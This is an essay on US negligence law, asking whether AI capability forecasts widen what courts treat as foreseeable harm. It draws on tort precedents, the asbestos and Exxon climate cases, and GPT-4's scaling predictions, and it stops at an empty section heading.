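# Does better forecasting of AI capabilities widen what the law treats as foreseeable harm?

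## Foreseeability in negligence law and the forecasting of AI capabilities

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people who carelessly injure others have to pay for the damage. A defendant is normally liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, a test called foreseeability. This test has become a practical matter for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they now predict what their next models will be able to do and publish some of the predictions.

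Suppose an AI company predicts in March that its next model will be able to break into computer networks with little human help. It releases the model in June. In August a user directs the model to attack a cold-storage firm that has never dealt with the company, gets control of the refrigeration and ruins $50 million of food and medicine. The user has no money, so the firm sues the company. The March prediction helps the firm, but how much depends on where in the lawsuit it comes up and on what exactly the company predicted.

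### The five elements

Judges in each US state have developed most of negligence law case by case, so the details vary by state. Courts generally require the plaintiff to prove five elements, which Abungu sets out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), an article on AI agents and US negligence law.

| Element | What the cold-storage firm must show | Who usually decides | Does foreseeability matter? |
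|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people like the firm | Judge | In most states |
| Breach | The developer took less care than the duty requires | Jury | Yes |
| Factual cause | The loss would not have happened without the careless act | Jury | No |
| Proximate cause | The loss is of the kind that made the act risky | Jury | Yes |
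| Injury | The firm suffered a loss that courts compensate | Jury | No |

However good the forecast was, a claim can still fail on factual cause or injury. The developer may argue that the user would have got in anyway with some other tool. A victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Courts also often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, as Choi describes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). That limit doesn't block the firm in the example, because spoiled food is property damage, but it might block a company that lost only a few days of sales.

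Foreseeability bears on the other three elements, which the tort scholar Zipursky (2009) calls its "triple role", and the question differs each time. For duty, the judge considers classes of people and conduct. For breach, the jury considers how much danger a reasonable developer would have seen in June, before the release. For proximate cause, the jury starts from the ruined food and asks whether this was the sort of harm that made the release dangerous.

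Abungu borrows an example from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, and they differ only in the damages they owe. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model has breached its duty whether the first victim loses a spreadsheet or a warehouse of medicine.

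### What the judge decides

The argument over who should rule on foreseeability goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person where she stood. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that a jury should decide whether remote victims can recover, as a question of proximate cause.

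Courts in most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, but those in Arizona, Wisconsin, Kentucky and New Mexico no longer do. In 2014 the Supreme Court of New Mexico held, in an opinion by Justice Chávez, that foreseeability is a question of fact relevant only to breach and legal (proximate) cause, and that judges who want to deny a duty must give specific policy reasons.

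California courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but at a high level of generality, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011). A truck driver had stopped to eat a snack beside a freeway, where a sign allowed only emergency parking. Adelelmo Cabral's pickup veered off the road at high speed and hit the trailer, killing Cabral. The jury assigned 90% of the fault to Cabral and 10% to the truck driver, but the Court of Appeal threw out the verdict because it considered such a collision too remote for any duty to exist. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that vehicles parked beside freeways, as a category, are clearly likely enough to be in the path of cars that leave the road. The truck's distance of 16 feet from the traffic lane, and the fact that Cabral had probably fallen asleep or become ill, might be relevant to the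 jury's decision but not to whether a duty existed.

A Californian judge deciding whether the developer owed the cold-storage firm a duty would consider a category of conduct, such as releasing models that can break into networks. One company's prediction about one model would add little to that decision, except as a sign of what the whole industry can expect. In New Mexico, it would add nothing to the decision about duty. The prediction matters mainly later, when the case is before the jury.

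A negligence case can end early if the court rules that the defendant owed no duty. Choi thinks some courts might accept that a developer owes no duty to distant victims whom it could not have foreseen at release, while others would treat this as a question of proximate cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues take the default rule to be that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers.

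### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant, who should have been on board, had left 21 hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak.

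Hand went through a long line of earlier decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. The owner's duty, he wrote, depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L.

He put no figures into the formula, but we can do so for the AI example. L is the $50 million loss. Suppose that, for the first three months, the company could have checked the identity and business of everyone who wanted to use the model on networks. Suppose also that these checks would have cost $400,000, which is B, and would have stopped the intruder.

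If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of such an intrusion at 0.1%, then P × L is 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000. The checks cost eight times the loss they could be expected to prevent, so a company that skips them is not negligent. If P is instead 2%, P × L is $1 million, which is two and a half times the cost of the checks, and skipping them is a breach. The threshold is P = B / L, which here is 0.8%.

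The checks and the possible loss are the same in both calculations. Only the probability of loss that the company had reason to believe in has changed, and a forecast can change it suddenly. As a result, the law requires a precaution in April that was optional in February.

Few precautions stop every intruder, so it is fair to compare the cost of a precaution with only the part of the expected loss it would remove. If the checks would have stopped half of the intrusions, they save $500,000 at the higher probability, and the company still has to make them. If they would have stopped only a third, they save about $333,000, and the company does not have to make them. A developer with a worrying forecast in its files can therefore still defend itself on the ground that no affordable precaution would have reduced the loss much.

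Two of the older cases Hand reviewed show how a forecast can affect a finding of negligence. In *The Sadie*, his court had agreed that it was negligent to leave a barge without a bargee in the face of storm warnings. In *The Trenton*, a storm arose after the bargee had gone away for the night, and the court excused the vessel; Hand remarked that no danger had been apparent at the time. The absence was much the same in both cases, and the outcomes differed because of the warnings.

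Jurors hear about likelihood, severity and available precautions, and judge whether the conduct was reasonable without multiplying anything. For most AI harms, nobody has an estimate of P precise enough to justify two significant figures. The formula is useful here mainly because it separates what a forecast can change (P, and sometimes L) from what it usually does not change.

### Type of harm and manner of harm

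The company's next defence is that it foresaw intrusions in general but not this one. Courts have a standard answer, which law schools often teach with *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi Supreme Court decision.

William Daniels, a minor who worked as a machinist, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room with an open-flame gas heater. On the plaintiffs' theory, a rat living in the machine got soaked in gasoline, ran to the heater, caught fire and ran back, igniting the vapour and causing an explosion that killed Daniels. His employer argued that nobody could foresee a burning rat. According to the extracts from the opinion in Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, the court located the negligence in the combination of gasoline and an open flame, and called whatever set off the explosion "incidental except as illustrating the range of foreseeability".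 An explosion was the foreseeable type of harm, whether or not anyone could have foreseen that a rat would cause it.

*The Flaming Rat Case*, a post on the law blog Abnormal Use, argues that the judges probably did not believe in the rat, since anyone who saw it would probably have died. It interprets the decision as resting on the employer's failure to warn Daniels and to enforce its own rules. The two readings are largely compatible, because the rat did not matter to the decision on either of them.

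The opinion also bears directly on published forecasts, because it treats a safety warning as evidence that the employer knew of the danger. The employer's witnesses testified repeatedly, as a defence, that the company told its workers not to use gasoline. The court thought this more relevant as evidence that the employer expected workers to use gasoline. It added that an employer must reasonably enforce its safety rules as well as adopt them.

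The line between type and manner is much less firm than the rat example suggests. In a case the English Court of Appeal decided in 1964, a factory worker was standing near a cauldron of hot liquid when its asbestos-cement cover fell in. Moisture in the cover turned to steam, and a little later the liquid erupted and burned him. Nobody had known that the cover could cause this. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but they treated the eruption as a different thing and awarded him nothing. He would have won if they had described the accident as a burn from hot liquid.

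Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends heavily on whose description of it the court accepts. Abungu expects plaintiffs in AI cases to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. In the example, the cold-storage firm would describe an intrusion into a computer network. The developer would describe an unknown flaw in the software of one make of refrigeration controller, which a model found on the instructions of a criminal the company had never heard of. Almost nothing is foreseeable at that level of detail. At the other extreme, "harm from AI" covers everything, so the foreseeability test would exclude nothing.

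California courts have resisted describing the risk narrowly, at least at the duty stage. The Supreme Court of California cited with approval an earlier ruling against a defendant that said it could not foresee a car striking a man "four feet inside the fog line" (the painted edge of the road), which was an "ultra-specific" way to define the risk. On proximate cause, courts commonly ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". But Abungu finds that most state courts want the jury to consider the particular plaintiff's particular injury at this stage, and a claim can still fail because the chain of events was too strange or the victim too remote.

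A capability forecast, meaning a prediction of what a model will be able to do, helps the plaintiff in this dispute over wording. The company itself wrote "break into computer networks" in March, so it will struggle to persuade a jury that this description is too general. The advantage is mostly limited to the kind of harm the forecast describes. If the same model had instead talked a user into a dangerous diet, a forecast about hacking would do little to show that the company should have foreseen that harm.

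### What the company knew and what it should have known

Courts judge breach by what the defendant knew (actual knowledge) or should have known (constructive knowledge) at the time, and they try to keep hindsight out.

Courts were applying the reasonable person standard by 1837, when *Vaughan v. Menlove* was decided. Rane discusses the case in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024). A man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the neighbour's cottages burned down. The man pleaded that he had honestly used his own best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent person. Rane adds that the reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who may sometimes text while driving.

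Past accidents are the usual evidence of actual knowledge. In the California Supreme Court case *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car had hit an occupied phone booth beside a boulevard. The plaintiff showed that another car had struck a booth in the same place about 20 months earlier. After that crash, the defendants had put up three steel posts facing the parking lot but none facing the boulevard.

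A new model has no past accidents to show that a harm was foreseeable, but a forecast can serve as evidence instead. If the March prediction reached the people who decided on the release, it is evidence of actual knowledge, and the plaintiff no longer has to rely on experts to argue about what the company ought to have expected. The prediction doesn't settle the matter, because the jury must decide what a reasonable developer who had heard it would have expected. If it was one engineer's hunch, with no tests to support it, and most developers would have dismissed it, a reasonable developer might have done the same, even though the hunch came true.

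The opposite case matters more for the industry. Here the company predicted nothing, but its competitors routinely tested early versions of their models in ways that would have revealed the ability. Choi writes that courts would expect every AI modeler, from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert, to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Following industry practice may not protect the company either if the whole industry is lagging. But Choi writes that a reasonable modeler need not apply cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

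On that view, a new forecasting method first widens liability for the developers that use it, because of what they actually know. Once the method is common, it also widens liability for developers that don't use it, because of what they should have known. Staying ignorant therefore gives a company some protection from liability at first, but the company loses most of that protection as the method spreads.

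### Training error, capability and harm

"The company predicted it" can refer to three kinds of forecast. The most precise are forecasts of training error, which for a language model is roughly how badly it guesses the next piece of text. Developers make these with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. A capability forecast predicts what the finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a defended network unaided. This is harder, and researchers dispute how far abilities can appear in large models without warning from smaller ones. A risk forecast predicts what harm a capability will lead to and how likely that harm is.

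To decide whether an injury was foreseeable, a judge or jury needs to know whether a reasonable developer would have expected this type of injury to people like the plaintiff, not whether the developer could predict its model's training error to three decimal places. A capability forecast helps establish foreseeability but is not enough on its own.

In the Hand example, P is the product of two numbers: the chance that the model can break into networks, and the chance that, if it can, someone will use it for an intrusion on this scale. Before March, the company puts the first at 4% and the second at 2.5%, so P is 0.1%. The new forecast raises the first number to 80%, which raises P to 2% and makes the identity checks compulsory. But the second number did not come from the capability forecast. It depends on who the users are, how well their targets defend themselves and what else criminals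 can already buy. If the true figure is 0.25% instead of 2.5%, P × L is only $125,000 even if the model is certain to have the ability, and the company may lawfully skip the checks.

A plaintiff does not always need an expert to supply the second number. In *Cabral*, the judges relied on common experience, which shows that drivers are sometimes drunk, distracted, sleepy or sick, to find it foreseeable that cars would leave the freeway. They did not rely on a statistical forecast. A jury could similarly reason that if a company gives the public a tool for breaking into networks, some people will use it to do so.

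The criminal's own choice complicates this, because courts today tend to treat misuse by a third party as an intervening cause, which relieves the defendant of liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger, will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that judges sometimes deem an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. A court like that would reject the cold-storage firm's claim even if the risk had been forecast perfectly.

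## Weather radio, asbestos and Exxon's climate forecasts

The barge owner in *The Sadie* had storm warnings. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) was a harder case because the forecast existed but the defendant's employees never heard it. Hand also wrote this opinion, fifteen years before the Carroll Towing formula, and Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprint it in full.

### The tugs that missed the forecast

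On 7 March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for ports to the north, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale hit them the next day near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow began to leak and sank on 10 March.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. On the morning of 8 March it predicted east and southeast winds, increasing the next day, Friday. The evening forecast was for "fresh to strong" winds. Neither tug received these reports. Each carried a radio, but the sets were the masters' own and did not work properly, and the one on the *Montrose* was homemade.

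Four other tugs, each also towing three loaded barges, had set out at about the same time, and all put in at the breakwater. The three masters who testified from those tugs had all heard the morning forecast or something like it. Judge Coxe, who tried the case as *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, concluded that none of them would have stopped without the radio reports. Hand was less sure that the morning report alone had made them stop, since the masters had also seen other tugs going in and one had noticed a falling barometer. But he thought the evening report should have removed any doubt. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* both testified that they would have turned in if they had heard such a report, although the *Hooper*'s master later qualified his answer.

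Hand conceded that even the evening report "scarcely foretold" winds of forty to fifty miles an hour for five hours or more. The bureau ordered no storm warning on that coast until 9:30 on the morning of 9 March, when the tows were well past the breakwater. The two masters had missed a routine prediction of stronger wind, and Hand held that a prudent master with a string of heavy barges would have acted on it. A forecast can therefore change what reasonable care requires even if it understates the danger.

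The tug owner's main defence was that no statute required radios on such tugs and that other owners did not supply them. The judges disagreed about the second point. Coxe found that carrying a radio was an almost universal practice, relying on a tug master's testimony that 90% of coastwise tugs had one. Hand found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. The findings can be reconciled, because Coxe counted tugs that carried radios while Hand counted owners who supplied them.

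Hand had no custom to rely on, but he held that the owner should have supplied radios anyway. In most cases, he wrote, reasonable prudence is what people in the trade ordinarily do, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. A tug with half a mile of barges behind it could not manoeuvre out of trouble, and its master had no other way to learn of a distant storm. Hand later expressed this weighing of a small burden against a large avoidable loss as B < P × L.

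The holding is a little narrower than its reputation. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so Hand did not have to overrule an industry that had considered radios and rejected them. The barges' owner also recovered only half its damages, because the barges had leaked and their pumps had failed in weather they should have survived.

New York's highest court took a similar view of custom in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Open Casebook prints beside the *Hooper* opinion. A tenant was badly cut when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. A lower court dismissed the claim because nobody had warned the landlord and no such accident had happened in the building before. The highest court held that the landlord could be on notice without an earlier accident in his building. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass in bathrooms, and landlords customarily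 fitted safer materials when they replaced the glass, which was enough to put the case to a jury. The court still ordered a new trial, because the jurors had heard about a statute that did not cover the old door.

The two cases suggest that a business must obtain and act on the forecasts and warnings available to it. For a frontier developer, that would mean at least reading what other companies and government testers publish about models like its own. But in *Hooper* the weather bureau had already made the forecasts, and the tug owner needed only a working receiver to hear them. A developer that wants a forecast of its own unreleased model usually has to make one. *Hooper* is little help in deciding whether the law requires it to do so, but the asbestos cases are more useful.

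### The duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs) disabled him. He then developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld a jury's award of about $79,000. The jury had found four of the six remaining manufacturers negligent, but it had also found Borel careless of his own safety, so the award rested on strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. Foreseeability still mattered, much as in negligence, because the claim was that the manufacturers had failed to warn him. Judge Wisdom, writing for the court, held that a seller has to warn only of dangers that are reasonably foreseeable.

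The manufacturers said that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, but one expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The manufacturers' own expert agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

They did have one reassuring study, a 1945 examination of insulation workers in Navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, which was too soon to look, because asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or longer to appear. The researchers themselves had said that their study did not give the full picture of what a worker breathes in over the years. In a study published in 1965, Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers'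 union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience.

The published literature was enough to show that the manufacturers should have known of the danger, but Wisdom also described what the law expects of manufacturers in general. A manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert", keep up with scientific discoveries, and test its product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". It may not simply wait for others to report a danger. None of the defendants had ever tested how their products affected the workers who installed them, or checked whether those workers breathed in more dust than the limit that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

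This is more demanding than Choi's standard for AI modelers, which requires only established techniques. An asbestos maker could not excuse itself by showing that the other makers didn't test either. If courts held frontier developers to the asbestos makers' standard, a company that had skipped the obvious tests would be in much the same legal position as one that had run them and seen the results.

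But a danger must be foreseeable or scientifically discoverable, which Wisdom called "an important limitation" on liability. A manufacturer that did all the research the danger called for and still found nothing would not have to warn of what it had missed. This limitation did not protect the manufacturers in *Borel*, because the danger had been discoverable for decades. Nine years later, the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to decide whether a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a danger that was not discoverable.

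### Dangers that nobody could have known about

The state-of-the-art defence is the argument that science could not yet have revealed a danger. European Union law has its own version, the development-risk defence. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered six groups of claims by asbestos workers and their families. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors had thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The court assumed this was true for the purpose of the ruling but still rejected the defence.

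The judges distinguished negligence from strict liability. Negligence depends on whether the defendant behaved reasonably, and a company that fails to warn of an unknowable danger has done nothing unreasonable. Strict liability, as New Jersey then understood it, depends on whether the product was reasonably safe. A product with a hidden danger and no warning is unsafe whatever anyone knew at the time, so the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the danger was unknowable. The judges supported this reasoning with three policy arguments.

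The first concerns who should pay. Manufacturers can insure themselves and add the premium to the price, so the people who profit from the product or use it share the cost of the injuries. The manufacturers objected that no one can price an unpredictable hazard and that everyone's premiums would rise. The judges saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost to leaving it with the victims.

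The second argument is that what scientists can discover about a hazard in a given year depends partly on how much industry has spent on research. A state-of-the-art defence would therefore let a whole industry benefit from having neglected safety research, while liability for unknown hazards gives it a reason to look for them.

The last is practical. To decide what was knowable in, say, 1940, a jury would have to work out what a scientist could have discovered with the tests available then. If the industry had underinvested in research, the jury would also have to estimate what more research would have shown. The judges doubted that jurors could do this, and thought the attempt would make trials slow and expensive.

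That last argument applies with some force to AI. Suppose a developer says that no test available in June could have revealed that its model could break into refrigeration controllers. Experts would have to reconstruct which tests existed, what they would have cost, and whether a better-funded safety team would have devised a new one. This would be easier because the period in dispute would be months rather than decades, but testing methods also change much faster in AI.

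New Jersey's experiment did not last long. Justice Schreiber wrote for the same court in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about Declomycin, an antibiotic that turned Carol Ann Feldman's teeth grey. Her father, a doctor, gave it to her several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was very young. The manufacturer said it had not known of the side effect.

Schreiber held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably available or obtainable information. A warning of an unknowable danger, he wrote, "warns one of nothing". He restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it. A federal court in New Jersey took that restriction literally in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) and held that asbestos makers still could not use the defence.

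*Feldman* also placed burdens on manufacturers. Schreiber made the company prove that it could not have known of the danger, since the company was the expert and often did its own testing. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant should have known. Under his opinion, complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients may give a manufacturer enough knowledge to require a warning, even without controlled studies. A manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale may also have to tell the people who already have the product.

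Lederle lost the appeal because of its own letters. In November 1962 it had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wanted to warn doctors that any drug in this family could stain children's teeth. The FDA agreed to the warning for the related drugs but wrote in 1963 that there was practically no clinical evidence on Declomycin. The company kept selling Declomycin without the warning until December of that year. Schreiber thought the company could have warned doctors without waiting for approval, and he ordered a new trial. A frontier developer that writes to a government agency about an expected danger and then releases the model unchanged would create the same kind of evidence.

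The Supreme Court of California also accepted that knowledge matters in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, where it allowed manufacturers to show that a risk was "neither known nor knowable" at the time of sale. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, sets out a separate defence for claims about design. The manufacturer is not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without spoiling the product. That defence depends on what the company could have built, regardless of what it had predicted.

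For AI, the state-of-the-art defence is still available in most of the situations that matter, but better forecasting makes it harder to use. Each new method makes some previously unknowable dangers discoverable, and a company that has predicted a danger can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Exxon's warming projections

Unlike the asbestos makers, who did too little research, Exxon did a good deal of it. In 2015, journalists reported on internal memos showing that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Until recently, most work on these documents focused on their wording, but Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the predictions themselves in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

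Rahmstorf and colleagues collected every available warming projection that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, had recorded between 1977 and 2003, many of which the company's own scientists had modelled. They compared these with the temperatures that followed and with projections by academic and government scientists. Most of the company's projections were accurate, and they were at least as skilful as the independent ones (skill is a score for how well a projection matches what later happened). Presenting the work at a conference, the researchers added that the company's scientists had correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable, and made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon the world could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

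A plaintiff can use the projections in two ways. In a claim for failure to warn, they are evidence of actual knowledge, like the March prediction in the cold-storage example. In a claim for deception, they contrast with what the company told the public. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK, 2023), Supran said the company's data contradicted its public statements, which had exaggerated uncertainties and criticised climate models. The second use is probably more dangerous for a defendant, because jurors can understand that a company said one thing in private and another in public without following any climate science.

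For a lawyer arguing negligence, the paper's finding that Exxon's projections agreed with independent ones is more useful than its headline result, that they were accurate. The agreement makes it difficult to dismiss the projections as one department's speculation. Accuracy matters less because courts judge negligence without hindsight, and in 1980 nobody could check a projection for 2010. If the projections had been wrong but every competent scientist had shared them, a reasonable company would still have had to take them seriously.

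The climate suits have largely been about questions other than Exxon's forecasts. Local governments have sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies in state courts for the costs of a warming climate, and the companies have argued that federal law bars state claims about worldwide emissions. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court let a suit by the city and county of Boulder against ExxonMobil and Suncor go ahead, and the companies asked the US Supreme Court to reverse that decision. This dispute comes before any trial and doesn't depend on how good Exxon's forecasts were.

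Causation is the other obstacle. Borel could not show whose fibres had scarred his lungs, but he had worked with the products of all six manufacturers, and the court let him recover from any of them because nobody could divide the injury among them. Climate plaintiffs have to trace their losses through the fuel burned by billions of people. The cold-storage firm would find causation easier to prove if it could establish which model the intruder had used.

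### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Arlington forecasts came from a public body that owned no tugs. It drew on what Hand called "the widest possible information" and published twice a day, so a master could compare its predictions with the actual weather and learn how far to trust them. AI capability forecasts have much weaker grounds for trust. Many come from the companies that build the models, which have commercial reasons to sound impressive, and a company can check its forecast of a given model only once. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accepts that some of the industry's boldest predictions may be too optimistic, but he also points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover new and poorly understood risks.

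A developer could therefore argue that an internal forecast was more like marketing than a weather forecast. That might persuade a jury to give it little weight, but it would not help the developer claim ignorance. The tug owner could say that its captains never heard the broadcast, but a company that made the forecast itself, as Exxon did, cannot make a similar claim. Ramakrishnan worries that for this reason the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating risks at all.

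Asbestos was already making people ill when the manufacturers failed to test it. A doctor in England had described a case in a textile worker in 1924, so anyone who examined insulation workers knew which disease to look for. Whether AI developers are in a similar position depends on the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that families have already sued over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and he cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On harms like these, a developer today looks much like an asbestos maker in the 1940s, because the danger is visible and the company has to find out how far its own product adds to it. A developer has a better claim to the state-of-the-art defence for a kind of harm that has never happened. Even then, *Borel* ties the amount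 of testing required to the size of the danger, so a plaintiff could argue that a possible catastrophe calls for extensive testing before anyone has been hurt.

The precedents fit AI worst in the underlying science. Exxon's scientists used the same physics as outside researchers, whose models gave similar answers. AI researchers have no comparable science for predicting a planned model's specific capabilities from its size. Their most reliable forecasts are still only of training error.

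This weakness makes it harder to use a capability forecast as proof of how likely a harm was, but it matters less for the duty to test. The masters in *Hooper* could not check the forecast before deciding whether to take shelter, but an AI company can check its prediction once the model exists. If the company in the example predicted in March that its model would break into networks, it could test the finished model before the June release. If thorough tests showed that the model could not do so, the March prediction would lose most of its force and the company would have a respectable defence. If the company ran no tests, it could not expect much sympathy if it argued that the forecast had been too uncertain to act on.

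## GPT-4 and the dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of training error in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023, along with GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The report also describes a prediction of how well the model would write code.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings. OpenAI therefore trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

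L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final error on OpenAI's own computer code, which the company kept out of the training data. C is the amount of computation used in training, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the curve to the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows, while c is the error that no amount of computation would remove. If b were −0.05, for example, ten thousand times more computation would cut the first term by about 37%.

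The small models were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after its training began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very close.

This success would be of little use to a plaintiff. The model's error would fall whether it was learning to find security holes or to indent code properly, so nobody could foresee a harm such as a ruined warehouse from the falling error.

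The second prediction used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short function in the programming language Python. Here the formula was

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI took its natural logarithm, averaged this over a set of problems P and reversed the sign. A pass rate of 100% on every problem gives zero, 50% gives about 0.69, and 10% gives about 2.3. The result fell along a smooth curve as computation grew, and OpenAI estimated the curve's constants, α and k, from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

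The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and so gives no curve to extend. OpenAI could therefore predict performance at a thousand times the compute only for abilities that its small models already showed occasionally.

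Even so, this was a real capability forecast, which helps a plaintiff show that such forecasts were feasible in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The statement creates no legal duty on its own, but a lawyer could ask a developer why it forecast coding scores and not success at hacking.

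OpenAI also reported that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend. A developer whose models are getting worse at a dangerous task therefore has little assurance that the next one will be worse too.

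### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear in larger models without any trace in smaller ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by simply extending the smaller models' scores (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022).

They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

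Another of their examples shows how experts can misread a failure. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM then beat chance with roughly eight times the computation and without the major design change they had proposed. If a company says that its next model can't do something dangerous because of how it is built, a court should ask what other evidence supports that claim.

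Wei and colleagues described such a jump as a change that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". That wording would help a defence lawyer argue that a harm was unforeseeable, but it covers only forecasts that extrapolate from the scores of smaller models. In the same paper, they warned that risks could also emerge, including inadvertent deception and harmful content, and they called the tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

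Since 2022, no frontier developer has been able to claim plausibly that it was unaware models can acquire abilities unexpectedly. That general knowledge does little to help a plaintiff, because "some new ability may appear" is almost as broad a description as "harm from AI". The plaintiff still has to show that the company had reason to expect the specific ability that led to the harm, or would have had reason if it had investigated properly.

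### All-or-nothing marking

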